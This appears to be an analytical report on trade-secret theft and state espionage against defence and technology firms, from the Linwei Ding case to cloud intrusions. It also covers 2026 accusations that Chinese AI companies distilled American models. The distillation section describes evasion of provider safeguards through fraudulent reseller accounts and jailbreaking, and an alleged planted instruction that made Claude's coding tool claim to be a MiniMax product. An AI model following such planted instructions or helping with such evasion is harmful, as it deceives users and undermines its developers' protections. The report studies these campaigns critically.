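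In late June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the files to benefit himself and the company he was forming (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, the evidence suggested that in the last months of 2023 Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge described what the trial evidence had shown as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two lawyers take the ruling as a sign that even a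 defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent (Adams and Brown, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, 2026).

The timing argument is strong because Ding's first uploads came before the first known job offer and long before any known plan to work with the Chinese state. A wish to start a company or get a better job easily explains them.

The point about making money is easier to challenge. Section 1831 covers any benefit to a foreign government, and a state laboratory that buys a better supercomputer benefits even if the seller only wants to be paid. Walter Liew also expected to make money from DuPont's process, and the appeals court upheld his espionage convictions. But Liew had signed contracts with a state-owned company, while Ding had only plans. An appeals court could disagree with Chhabria about what counts as a benefit and still find that prosecutors had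 failed to connect that benefit to the theft.

The court record shows a theft for a private venture, with no proof that a state directed it. The Chinese government could still have played a part. Talent programs reward people for bringing knowledge home, so a government can encourage thefts without ordering them or knowing about them in advance.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today puts it at $25,000, so one figure probably has a misplaced zero.

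Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended to cause one, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They also cited Chhabria's earlier findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company running.

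On this evidence, the stolen files have been worth very little to China so far. The main doubt is whether anyone else has copies. Ding was in China for part of November and December 2023, while the files were still in his personal account, and he could use another personal Google account from there. FBI agents seized his devices and searched both accounts in January 2024, but this could not rule out that he had already shown the files to someone.

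Both sides have appealed, and both appeals were pending in October 2026. Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is seeking to restore the espionage verdicts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime. They can appeal here because the jury convicted Ding before the acquittal, and an appeal court could restore that verdict without a new trial.

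### Sanctions on Ding's company and its investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money after Ding applied to MiraclePlus's program and advertised his experience with Google's internal systems.

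The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires sanctions when the president determines that a theft of trade secrets is reasonably likely to cause, or has materially contributed to, a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. The law also covers people and companies that gave significant support to the theft. The president must impose at least five of the twelve measures it lists. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* describes the first use of the law, in February 2026.

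These sanctions are weak evidence of state involvement because the government could impose them without proving its case to a jury or showing that anyone had intended to help China's government. They do show how differently two branches of the American government viewed the theft. Seven weeks after a judge gave Ding less than a year in prison, the State Department was treating his theft as a significant threat to the country.

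China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from its own research, not from stolen trade secrets. The ministry would probably have said the same whether or not Chinese companies had benefited from thefts, so its denial is not much evidence either way.

### Other engineers accused of taking technology secrets

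Ding's sentence was short compared with that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Los Angeles-area research company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in July 2025 and later received 46 months in prison. His sentence may have been longer largely because the secrets concerned technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. The government sometimes uses trade secret law to punish the theft of military technology, as it did in Gong's case.

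In a third case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data. The sentence was time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three engineers in California with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and moving some of them to Iran. The charges were for theft and obstruction, not economic espionage. Files in Iran would not by themselves prove that the engineers meant to help its government, and prosecutors failed to prove that kind of intent against Ding.

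Taiwan treats some thefts from chip companies as a matter of national security. In August 2025, its prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of secrets about the most advanced manufacturing process at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment and is based in Japan, a country friendly to Taiwan. Prosecutors alleged that he got the information from TSMC engineers to help Tokyo Electron win more of TSMC's business.

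## Network intrusions into defence contractors and technology firms

Ding, like most of the spies described so far, stole from an organisation that had given him access. Hackers can steal files from abroad without recruiting an insider. Their intrusions allow the closest thing to a fair comparison of the two secrecy regimes, because the same states attacked companies and weapons programs in the same years.

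*A secret NSA map shows successful Chinese attacks* (Paganini, 2015) described a National Security Agency map, published by NBC News, of the victims of Chinese hackers. The security firm LIFARS (2015) reported that the map marked more than 600 corporate, private and government targets breached over five years. They included Google and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter. Each dot marks a successful intrusion but does not show what information the hackers took or which rules protected it.

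A defence contractor usually keeps classified files on separate networks and does much of its other work on ordinary ones. Only export law and the company's own security protect files on the ordinary networks, so thefts from them are not evidence that classification fails. The most useful comparison is therefore between the two kinds of network within the same company.

### How investigators identify the hackers

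Investigators start with traces such as the software the hackers used, the servers they worked from and the files they looked for. They group intrusions with similar traces under an invented name, then try to connect the group to a government. The evidence linking two intrusions to each other is usually stronger than the evidence of who ordered them.

A familiar tool is weak evidence of who carried out an intrusion, because hackers copy and share tools. Whoever stole restricted F-35 data in Australia used China Chopper, a program Chinese hackers had often used before, for part of the attack. Fortune (2017) reported that Australian officials did not name a culprit. The location of a server is also weak evidence, because hackers can route traffic through machines in other countries.

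The best evidence of who carried out an intrusion comes from the hackers' side, such as their emails, a seized server or a spy in their government. Intelligence agencies often keep this evidence secret, so outsiders have to judge the agencies' conclusions without seeing it. Attribution may also be getting harder. Lee (2026) argues in the opinion article *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks more difficult to detect and punish.

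### Su Bin and the stolen aircraft files

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, worked with two Chinese military officers from 2008 to 2014 to steal aircraft designs from American companies. One officer broke into the networks and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su told him which to take. One list was 1,467 pages long, and Su picked 146 files and folders from it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Su also translated stolen documents and helped write reports on them for a department of the Chinese military's General Staff. His emails therefore show the intended recipient of the material, which investigators can rarely prove.

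In their largest known theft, the hackers took files on the C-17 military transport aircraft from Boeing. They wrote that they first gained access in January 2010. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* reports that more than 630,000 files were stolen, but the prosecutors' filing cites one hacker's claim of 85,000. Boeing seems to have learned of the theft from the government, since it publicly thanked officials for raising their concerns. If it knew nothing before the investigation that led to Su's arrest in June 2014, the theft could have gone unnoticed for up to four years.

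It is less clear whether the group reached classified files. In emails quoted by Defense News (2016), the hackers said that the C-17 data was in a "secret network" that was normally physically isolated and connected only after project staff entered a code. They described reaching it as slow and painstaking. But Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reported that there was no evidence the stolen data included classified information. The hackers may simply have meant a well-protected company network. Either way, a patient intruder can wait for a chance to enter a network that is isolated only part of the time.

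Su described the files from another weapons project, which prosecutors called only "Project A", as the "highest-level classification" of American military material the group had seen. But he was writing to impress the files' recipients, and prosecutors treated the thefts as involving trade secrets and export-controlled data. The public evidence therefore neither proves nor rules out the theft of classified files.

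The group, working for a foreign military, took much less information about Lockheed Martin's F-22 and F-35 fighters, but it did take the F-35's flight test plan, which skilled staff had spent nearly 60,000 hours preparing. To show that the plan was a trade secret, prosecutors submitted a statement that its details were not public and that the company had restricted access to it. The same legal test applied to Ding's files from Google.

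The value of the stolen C-17 files to China is uncertain. The Air Force officer in charge of the C-17 program estimated that seven of the stolen technical manuals had cost at least $1.5 million to produce. An expert hired by the defence, who had not seen the manuals, put the figure at about $740,000. Neither figure measures what the manuals saved Chinese engineers. Su complained that one Chinese company was "too stingy" when it paid $5,000. The manufacturer of the Y-20, a Chinese transport that looks like the C-17, is suspected of using stolen files, but the resemblance does not prove that its designers did so.

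Su pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring to hack computers and export military data illegally. He received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. He was not convicted of economic espionage, even though the evidence that he served a foreign state was far stronger than in Ding's case.

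### How much F-35 data did China take?

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe a much larger theft, in which Chinese hackers took "many terabytes" of F-35 data, including details of the radar and engine, according to The Diplomat (2015). American investigators called this series of attacks Byzantine Hades and traced it to a unit of the Chinese military. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the same leaked document recorded more than 500 significant intrusions into Pentagon systems and listed designs for nuclear submarines and anti-aircraft missiles among the losses.

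Fortune may have been mistaken in describing the stolen F-35 data as top secret. The Washington Times applied that label to the NSA document, and an agency can classify its account of a theft even if the stolen files were unclassified. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that he was confident classified F-35 material was well protected but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information, according to Breaking Defense (2013). Alexander's Reuters report, *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*, quotes him as only "reasonably confident" about the classified material.

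Kendall had access to the secret assessments, but he was also responsible for the program and had a reason to reassure senators. His admission about unclassified data is more convincing because it embarrassed his own department. He said such thefts reduced the cost and time rivals needed to design their own aircraft, but the press accounts don't say by how much. The head of the Chinese company that built the J-31 stealth fighter boasted that it would beat the F-35, though most aviation experts doubted this.

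### The theft of clearance files

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background investigations for much of the government, discovered that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. The records included the details people provide to get a security clearance, such as past addresses, jobs, finances and health. American officials blamed China.

The Office of Personnel Management found one intruder and removed it from the network in May 2014. According to Dark Reading, a second intruder remained and had taken the background files by early August 2014 and fingerprint data by March 2015. The office noticed that spring, about eight months after the main theft. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that investigators for a House committee later found traces of hackers dating from 2012 and concluded that nobody would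 ever know everything the hackers had taken, because the office had not kept adequate logs.

The files were on unclassified systems, so the hackers did not need to enter a classified network. The theft still weakened the protection of classified information, because the government's vetting files described in detail the people it trusted with secrets. A foreign intelligence service could use them to look for cleared people with debts, relatives abroad or other weaknesses. A comparable theft from a single company would not expose the staff of so many secret programs at once.

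### Two intrusions into the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains America's nuclear weapons. Hackers have reached its computers at least twice through faults in commercial software.

The first case became public in December 2020. Hackers had tampered with updates to network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and customers unknowingly installed them. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign while investigating a breach of its own network, about nine months after the first tampered updates went out. *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that the agency was among the victims. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

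The day after the news broke, the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) said that the malicious software had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security work. The investigation was in its first days, and the department had good reason to calm the public. The statement is reasonable evidence that nobody had yet found the hackers on a classified network, but it could not show that they had never been there.

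In July 2025 hackers got into the agency again, this time through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A person with knowledge of the attack said no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). An Energy Department spokesman said the attack began affecting the department on 18 July, according to beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*. The breach became public within a week, much sooner than in the SolarWinds case.

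*Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reported that Microsoft had seen three Chinese groups using the SharePoint flaw since at least 7 July. The headline goes further than the article's evidence. Microsoft named groups exploiting the flaw in general and was still investigating others, so its statement did not establish which group had entered the weapons agency.

The agency was one of more than 148 victims, according to CPO Magazine. Others included the National Institutes of Health, Florida's tax department and governments in Europe and the Middle East. A weapons agency that uses common office software is exposed to that software's flaws, however strict its rules for classified documents are. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that the department, including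 the weapons agency, had addressed only some of the weaknesses identified earlier in its unclassified systems.

### Google and the companies that kept quiet

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and got into selected Gmail accounts. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies, including Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley. Google was the only one to confirm it was a victim and publicly blame China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

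The hackers looked for the code that handles logins, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies keep their cryptographic keys. A state that understands a company's login system can use that knowledge to read customers' email, so the theft may be valuable even if nobody copies a product.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the company's email service. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 Aurora attacks. Microsoft had high confidence that Storm-0558 was a distinct group, despite slight overlaps with others, including Violet Typhoon, which Microsoft named again in the 2025 SharePoint attacks.

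The hacking group Storm-0558 had a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to confirm that a user has logged in, so anyone who holds one can forge that confirmation. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw made it work for organisations too. This let the hackers open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They read mail at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department said the hackers had not entered its classified systems.

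The State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, a month after the earliest break-in that Microsoft could date, an alert written by the department's security team revealed unusual access to the department's mail. The alert used detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so customers without that licence could not have run the same check.

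The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the failure was partly specific to Microsoft.

Nobody has established how long the theft of the key went unnoticed. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft without finding the answer. In September 2023 it published a probable cause. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of that account, but did not correct it until March 2024. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, after hacking the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft bought. If the group took the key then, as Microsoft suspects, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

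In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had read highly sensitive corporate email and reached some of its source code. It blamed the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds attack. Within about three years, that group had therefore got into both Microsoft and the unclassified systems of a nuclear weapons agency.

### The breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

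The OpenAI breach is good evidence that a company can lose technical information without outsiders hearing of it for more than a year, but it should not count as a state intrusion. It is unclear how OpenAI could have been sure about the hacker without help from an agency with its own foreign intelligence.

More recently, a group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The impersonation does not show that the group entered Anthropic's network. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes how Chinese firms have copied the abilities of American models by distillation. This involves training on a model's outputs, which does not require breaking into the developer's network.

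A lack of publicly confirmed state intrusions would be weak evidence that AI developers are safe. The OpenAI case became known only through a newspaper, and reviewers reportedly consider both OpenAI and Anthropic too poorly protected to reliably stop state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

### Do isolated networks keep hackers out?

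| Intrusion | Who is blamed | Approximate delay | Classified network entered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009–10 | China | Unclear | Not applicable |
| Boeing's C-17 files, from 2010 | China | Up to 4 years | No good evidence of it |
| Clearance files, 2014–15 | China | 8 months after the main theft | No |
| Nuclear weapons agency, through SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | Up to 9 months | No, by an early official statement |
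| Microsoft's email service, 2023 | China | A month or more for the emails, unknown for the key | No, according to the State Department |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | A private individual | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Nuclear weapons agency, through SharePoint, 2025 | Chinese groups suspected | Days | None known |

The government's known losses in the table came from unclassified systems. One explanation is that isolation protects classified networks. A hacker abroad cannot directly reach a network with no outside connection, and needs someone or something to carry software in and data out. Hackers may also have had less need to target classified networks, because unclassified ones held valuable files that were easier to reach.

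The other explanation is that the government keeps breaches of classified networks secret, so the public may learn of them years later or never. It kept one important breach at least partly secret. In 2008 malicious software from an infected flash drive spread to classified American military networks, starting with a laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, publicly confirmed this only in 2010. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency but did not say whether any secrets had left the network.

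Snowden's documents offer a partial check, because NSA staff wrote them for colleagues with clearances and had no need to reassure the public. Press accounts of the documents describe very serious losses but do not establish that any came from a classified network. The submarine designs are the most worrying loss, since much information about nuclear submarines is classified. The documents are more than a decade old, and the NSA may have shared what it knew about the worst breaches with an even smaller group.

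Isolation also depends on people keeping classified information on approved systems. Wen Ho Lee moved weapons codes from a classified system to an unclassified one at Los Alamos. In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) announced an investigation into the processing of classified information on unapproved systems at a California laboratory belonging to the nuclear weapons agency. The notice does not allege espionage, but a hacker who reached such a system could take secrets without entering a classified network.

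Isolation probably explains much of the difference. The reasoning is sound, and even the hackers who stole data from Boeing had difficulty with a partly isolated network. But public evidence cannot show how often classified networks have been breached. Isolation also does little to stop a cleared insider like Jonathan Toebbe, who carried submarine secrets out on paper.

Companies can also isolate their most valuable files, even without a classification law. Doing so slows work because engineers can no longer reach those files from their ordinary computers.

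## Official and company reports of Chinese operations against AI firms

Most of the recent accusations that China spies on AI companies have never reached a court. They come from companies describing their own customers, agencies summarising secret evidence, and officials talking to reporters anonymously. No defence lawyer has questioned these sources, so their claims deserve less confidence than the theft verdicts against Ding. But the claims include kinds of operation that no trial has yet covered.

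### How a rival can learn from a model's answers

To distill a stronger model, a company sends it many questions, written by people or software, through customer accounts. It then trains its own model to answer the same way. With enough examples, its model also improves on questions it has never seen, because it has learned general methods such as breaking a problem into steps.

The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, or write out its reasoning so that the weaker model learns how to reach an answer. The rival never gets the stronger model's code or weights, so it still needs engineers and chips to build and train its own model.

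Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls the technique widely used and legitimate but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission.

### Anthropic's account of 16 million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

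| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
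| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 percent.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the three companies got around this restriction through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

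Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say when the three campaigns began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it took to detect them. It has an advantage over most victims of espionage because it can keep a record of every answer it gave. Investigators had to rely on Fuchs's memory and Soviet cables to reconstruct what he had taken.

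Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. The evidence it cited, including customers' payment details and working patterns, can support such attributions, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because the three companies compete with it and it used the same announcement to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported.

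Other American developers made similar accusations that month, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own records. OpenAI wrote to a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models, using new, disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Lawfare reported that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the House committee on China that xAI had made similar accusations. These companies share Anthropic's commercial interest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation from a disinterested source.

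### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, released a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. Kratsios cited government information but did not publish it, and he named no companies.

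The memo committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies and coordinating their defences, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came about three weeks before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. The timing gave the White House a reason to publicise the accusation, which could still be true.

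Some press reports made the memo sound like it was about hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the foreign entities as breaking into American networks, which distillation through customer accounts does not involve.

The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai described the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. That may well be one American motive, but it does not answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

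### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave much more detail on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect American civilian networks.) The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

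The agencies described some methods that Anthropic had not. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. MiniMax allegedly planted instructions to make Claude's coding tool respond as if it were a MiniMax product.

The agencies' lists of distilled models are poor evidence of which American model contributed to which Chinese one. The agencies listed twelve models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that would not explain why they included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. Their list for Moonshot includes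 gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These problems suggest careless drafting more than a false accusation, since the companies' own records also indicate distillation.

The agencies said the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. A government can be aware of what its companies are doing without having directed it, and the agencies did not accuse Chinese intelligence of running the campaigns.

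A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China's progress reflected its own scientific strength and urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. Neither spokesperson addressed the claims about accounts and resellers.

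### How much did the Chinese models improve?

The agencies said distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper for the six companies, but they did not say how much time or money it had saved. Anthropic attributed Chinese progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models and also gave no figure. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, although they can appear to match them at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, test scores make the Chinese companies' gains look larger than they are.

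To measure how much the American answers helped, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek published a similar comparison for distilling that model into a smaller one. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on a difficult mathematics exam after learning by trial and error, while the same starting model scored 73 percent after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

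That is a large gain from a modest number of examples, fewer than MiniMax allegedly took from Claude. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning and was training a much smaller model. A company already close to the frontier has less to learn from a rival, and Anthropic tries to detect and block requests for Claude's reasoning. The result shows that distillation can work very well, but not how much Moonshot or MiniMax got from it.

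The amount of text taken from American models is a poor measure of how much a developer gains from it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 percent of the total. But developers use such answers mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can matter a lot, as it did for East German industry.

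The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said its figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. The true cost was certainly higher, but the agencies did not estimate how much of the difference was due to distillation.

### Is distillation espionage?

There is a good argument that the three Chinese companies breached a contract. Anthropic complained that they had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and Mahmood also described their conduct as a violation of terms of service. The answers they received are hard to call secret, because Anthropic sells them to millions of people, and trade secret law permits reverse engineering.

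Fortune (2026) raised the related question of where standard industry practice begins. American developers have trained their own models on copyrighted books and articles without permission. This weakens their moral complaint more than their legal one, because a Chinese company can break its contract with a developer regardless of how that developer trained its models.

The argument is less convincing about the methods. Federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret, and the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts. The most plausible trade secret is Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct. A court would have to decide whether that reasoning was secret and whether Anthropic had protected it well enough. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors would also have to prove intent or knowledge. They lacked that proof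 against Ding, even though they had far more evidence about his plans.

American officials have not treated the question of whether distillation is theft as settled either. CNN described the September accusation as one of trade secret theft, but in their own summary the agencies accuse the companies of violating terms of use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies whose distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not.

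In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of these campaigns, create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them. An article in Just Security argues that the government already has the legal powers it needs, including export restrictions, and should use them because the companies' technical defences have not been enough. A Lawfare article expresses doubt that the White House plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

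A comparison of secrecy regimes should probably count distillation separately from penetrations, because nobody broke into a protected network or recruited an insider. The closest parallel is the Soviet copying of Intel's 8080A chip. An AI company that sells its model's answers has to give competitors something to learn from, whereas a state could not distill a classified model that its owner offered to no outsiders.

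### Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive

The other major accusation of 2026 is against Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that she was passing information to Chinese officials. Megaspeed was a large customer of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. American law restricts Nvidia's sales to China. Alice Huang had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

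Nvidia replied that Jensen Huang's contacts with the woman were "not unusual or unexpected" because chief executives meet customers, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the report baseless. Huang later acknowledged an affair, so Nvidia's first statement was at best incomplete. He resigned in November over a relationship with an employee, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

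The most specific claim appeared in The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). People with knowledge of the intelligence said that Alice Huang was in contact with a Ministry of State Security officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the same service. Neither responded to the newspaper's questions. Jensen Huang told senators that the relationship ran from 2024 through 2025, so it overlapped with the reported contacts for most of a year.

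Nobody has charged Alice Huang with a crime. American officials agree on the underlying facts about her but interpret them differently, according to anonymous sources cited in *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

| Official or agency | Reported view |
|---|---|
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser | The Ministry of State Security had recruited her, potentially as an asset (a source who is not an officer) |
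| CIA | The reports do not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but new evidence may emerge |
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | It is unclear whether she was an asset |

The CIA's analysts think she was in contact with the service because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with it. Contact alone does not prove recruitment, since many Chinese business people must deal with the same officers. But the law could also have made it hard for her to refuse if an officer had asked her about Nvidia. Trump and Vice President JD Vance said Jensen Huang was not a security threat, but Trump is not neutral, because he owns Nvidia shares and regards Huang as a valuable ally.

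No public evidence shows that Nvidia lost any technical secrets. Its board reportedly saw no sign of a loss, which is mildly reassuring, but a person can read or copy a file without leaving an obvious trace. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, lawmakers said Huang had told them in a closed interview on 1 December that the woman had been alone with his computer at least once. They did not claim that she had copied anything. Boggs (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*, also reported lawmakers' concerns about Huang's devices. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy.

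### The warning Nvidia never received

When the story broke, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company was confident that the government would tell it if anyone posed a threat to American industry. The government did not do so in this case. American surveillance of Alice Huang had picked up Jensen Huang, but officials never gave him a defensive briefing, in which counterintelligence officers warn a person that a foreign service may be targeting them. The New York Times reported that advisers told Trump at least twice about the relationship and her links to Chinese intelligence, and that he made clear he did not want to intervene.

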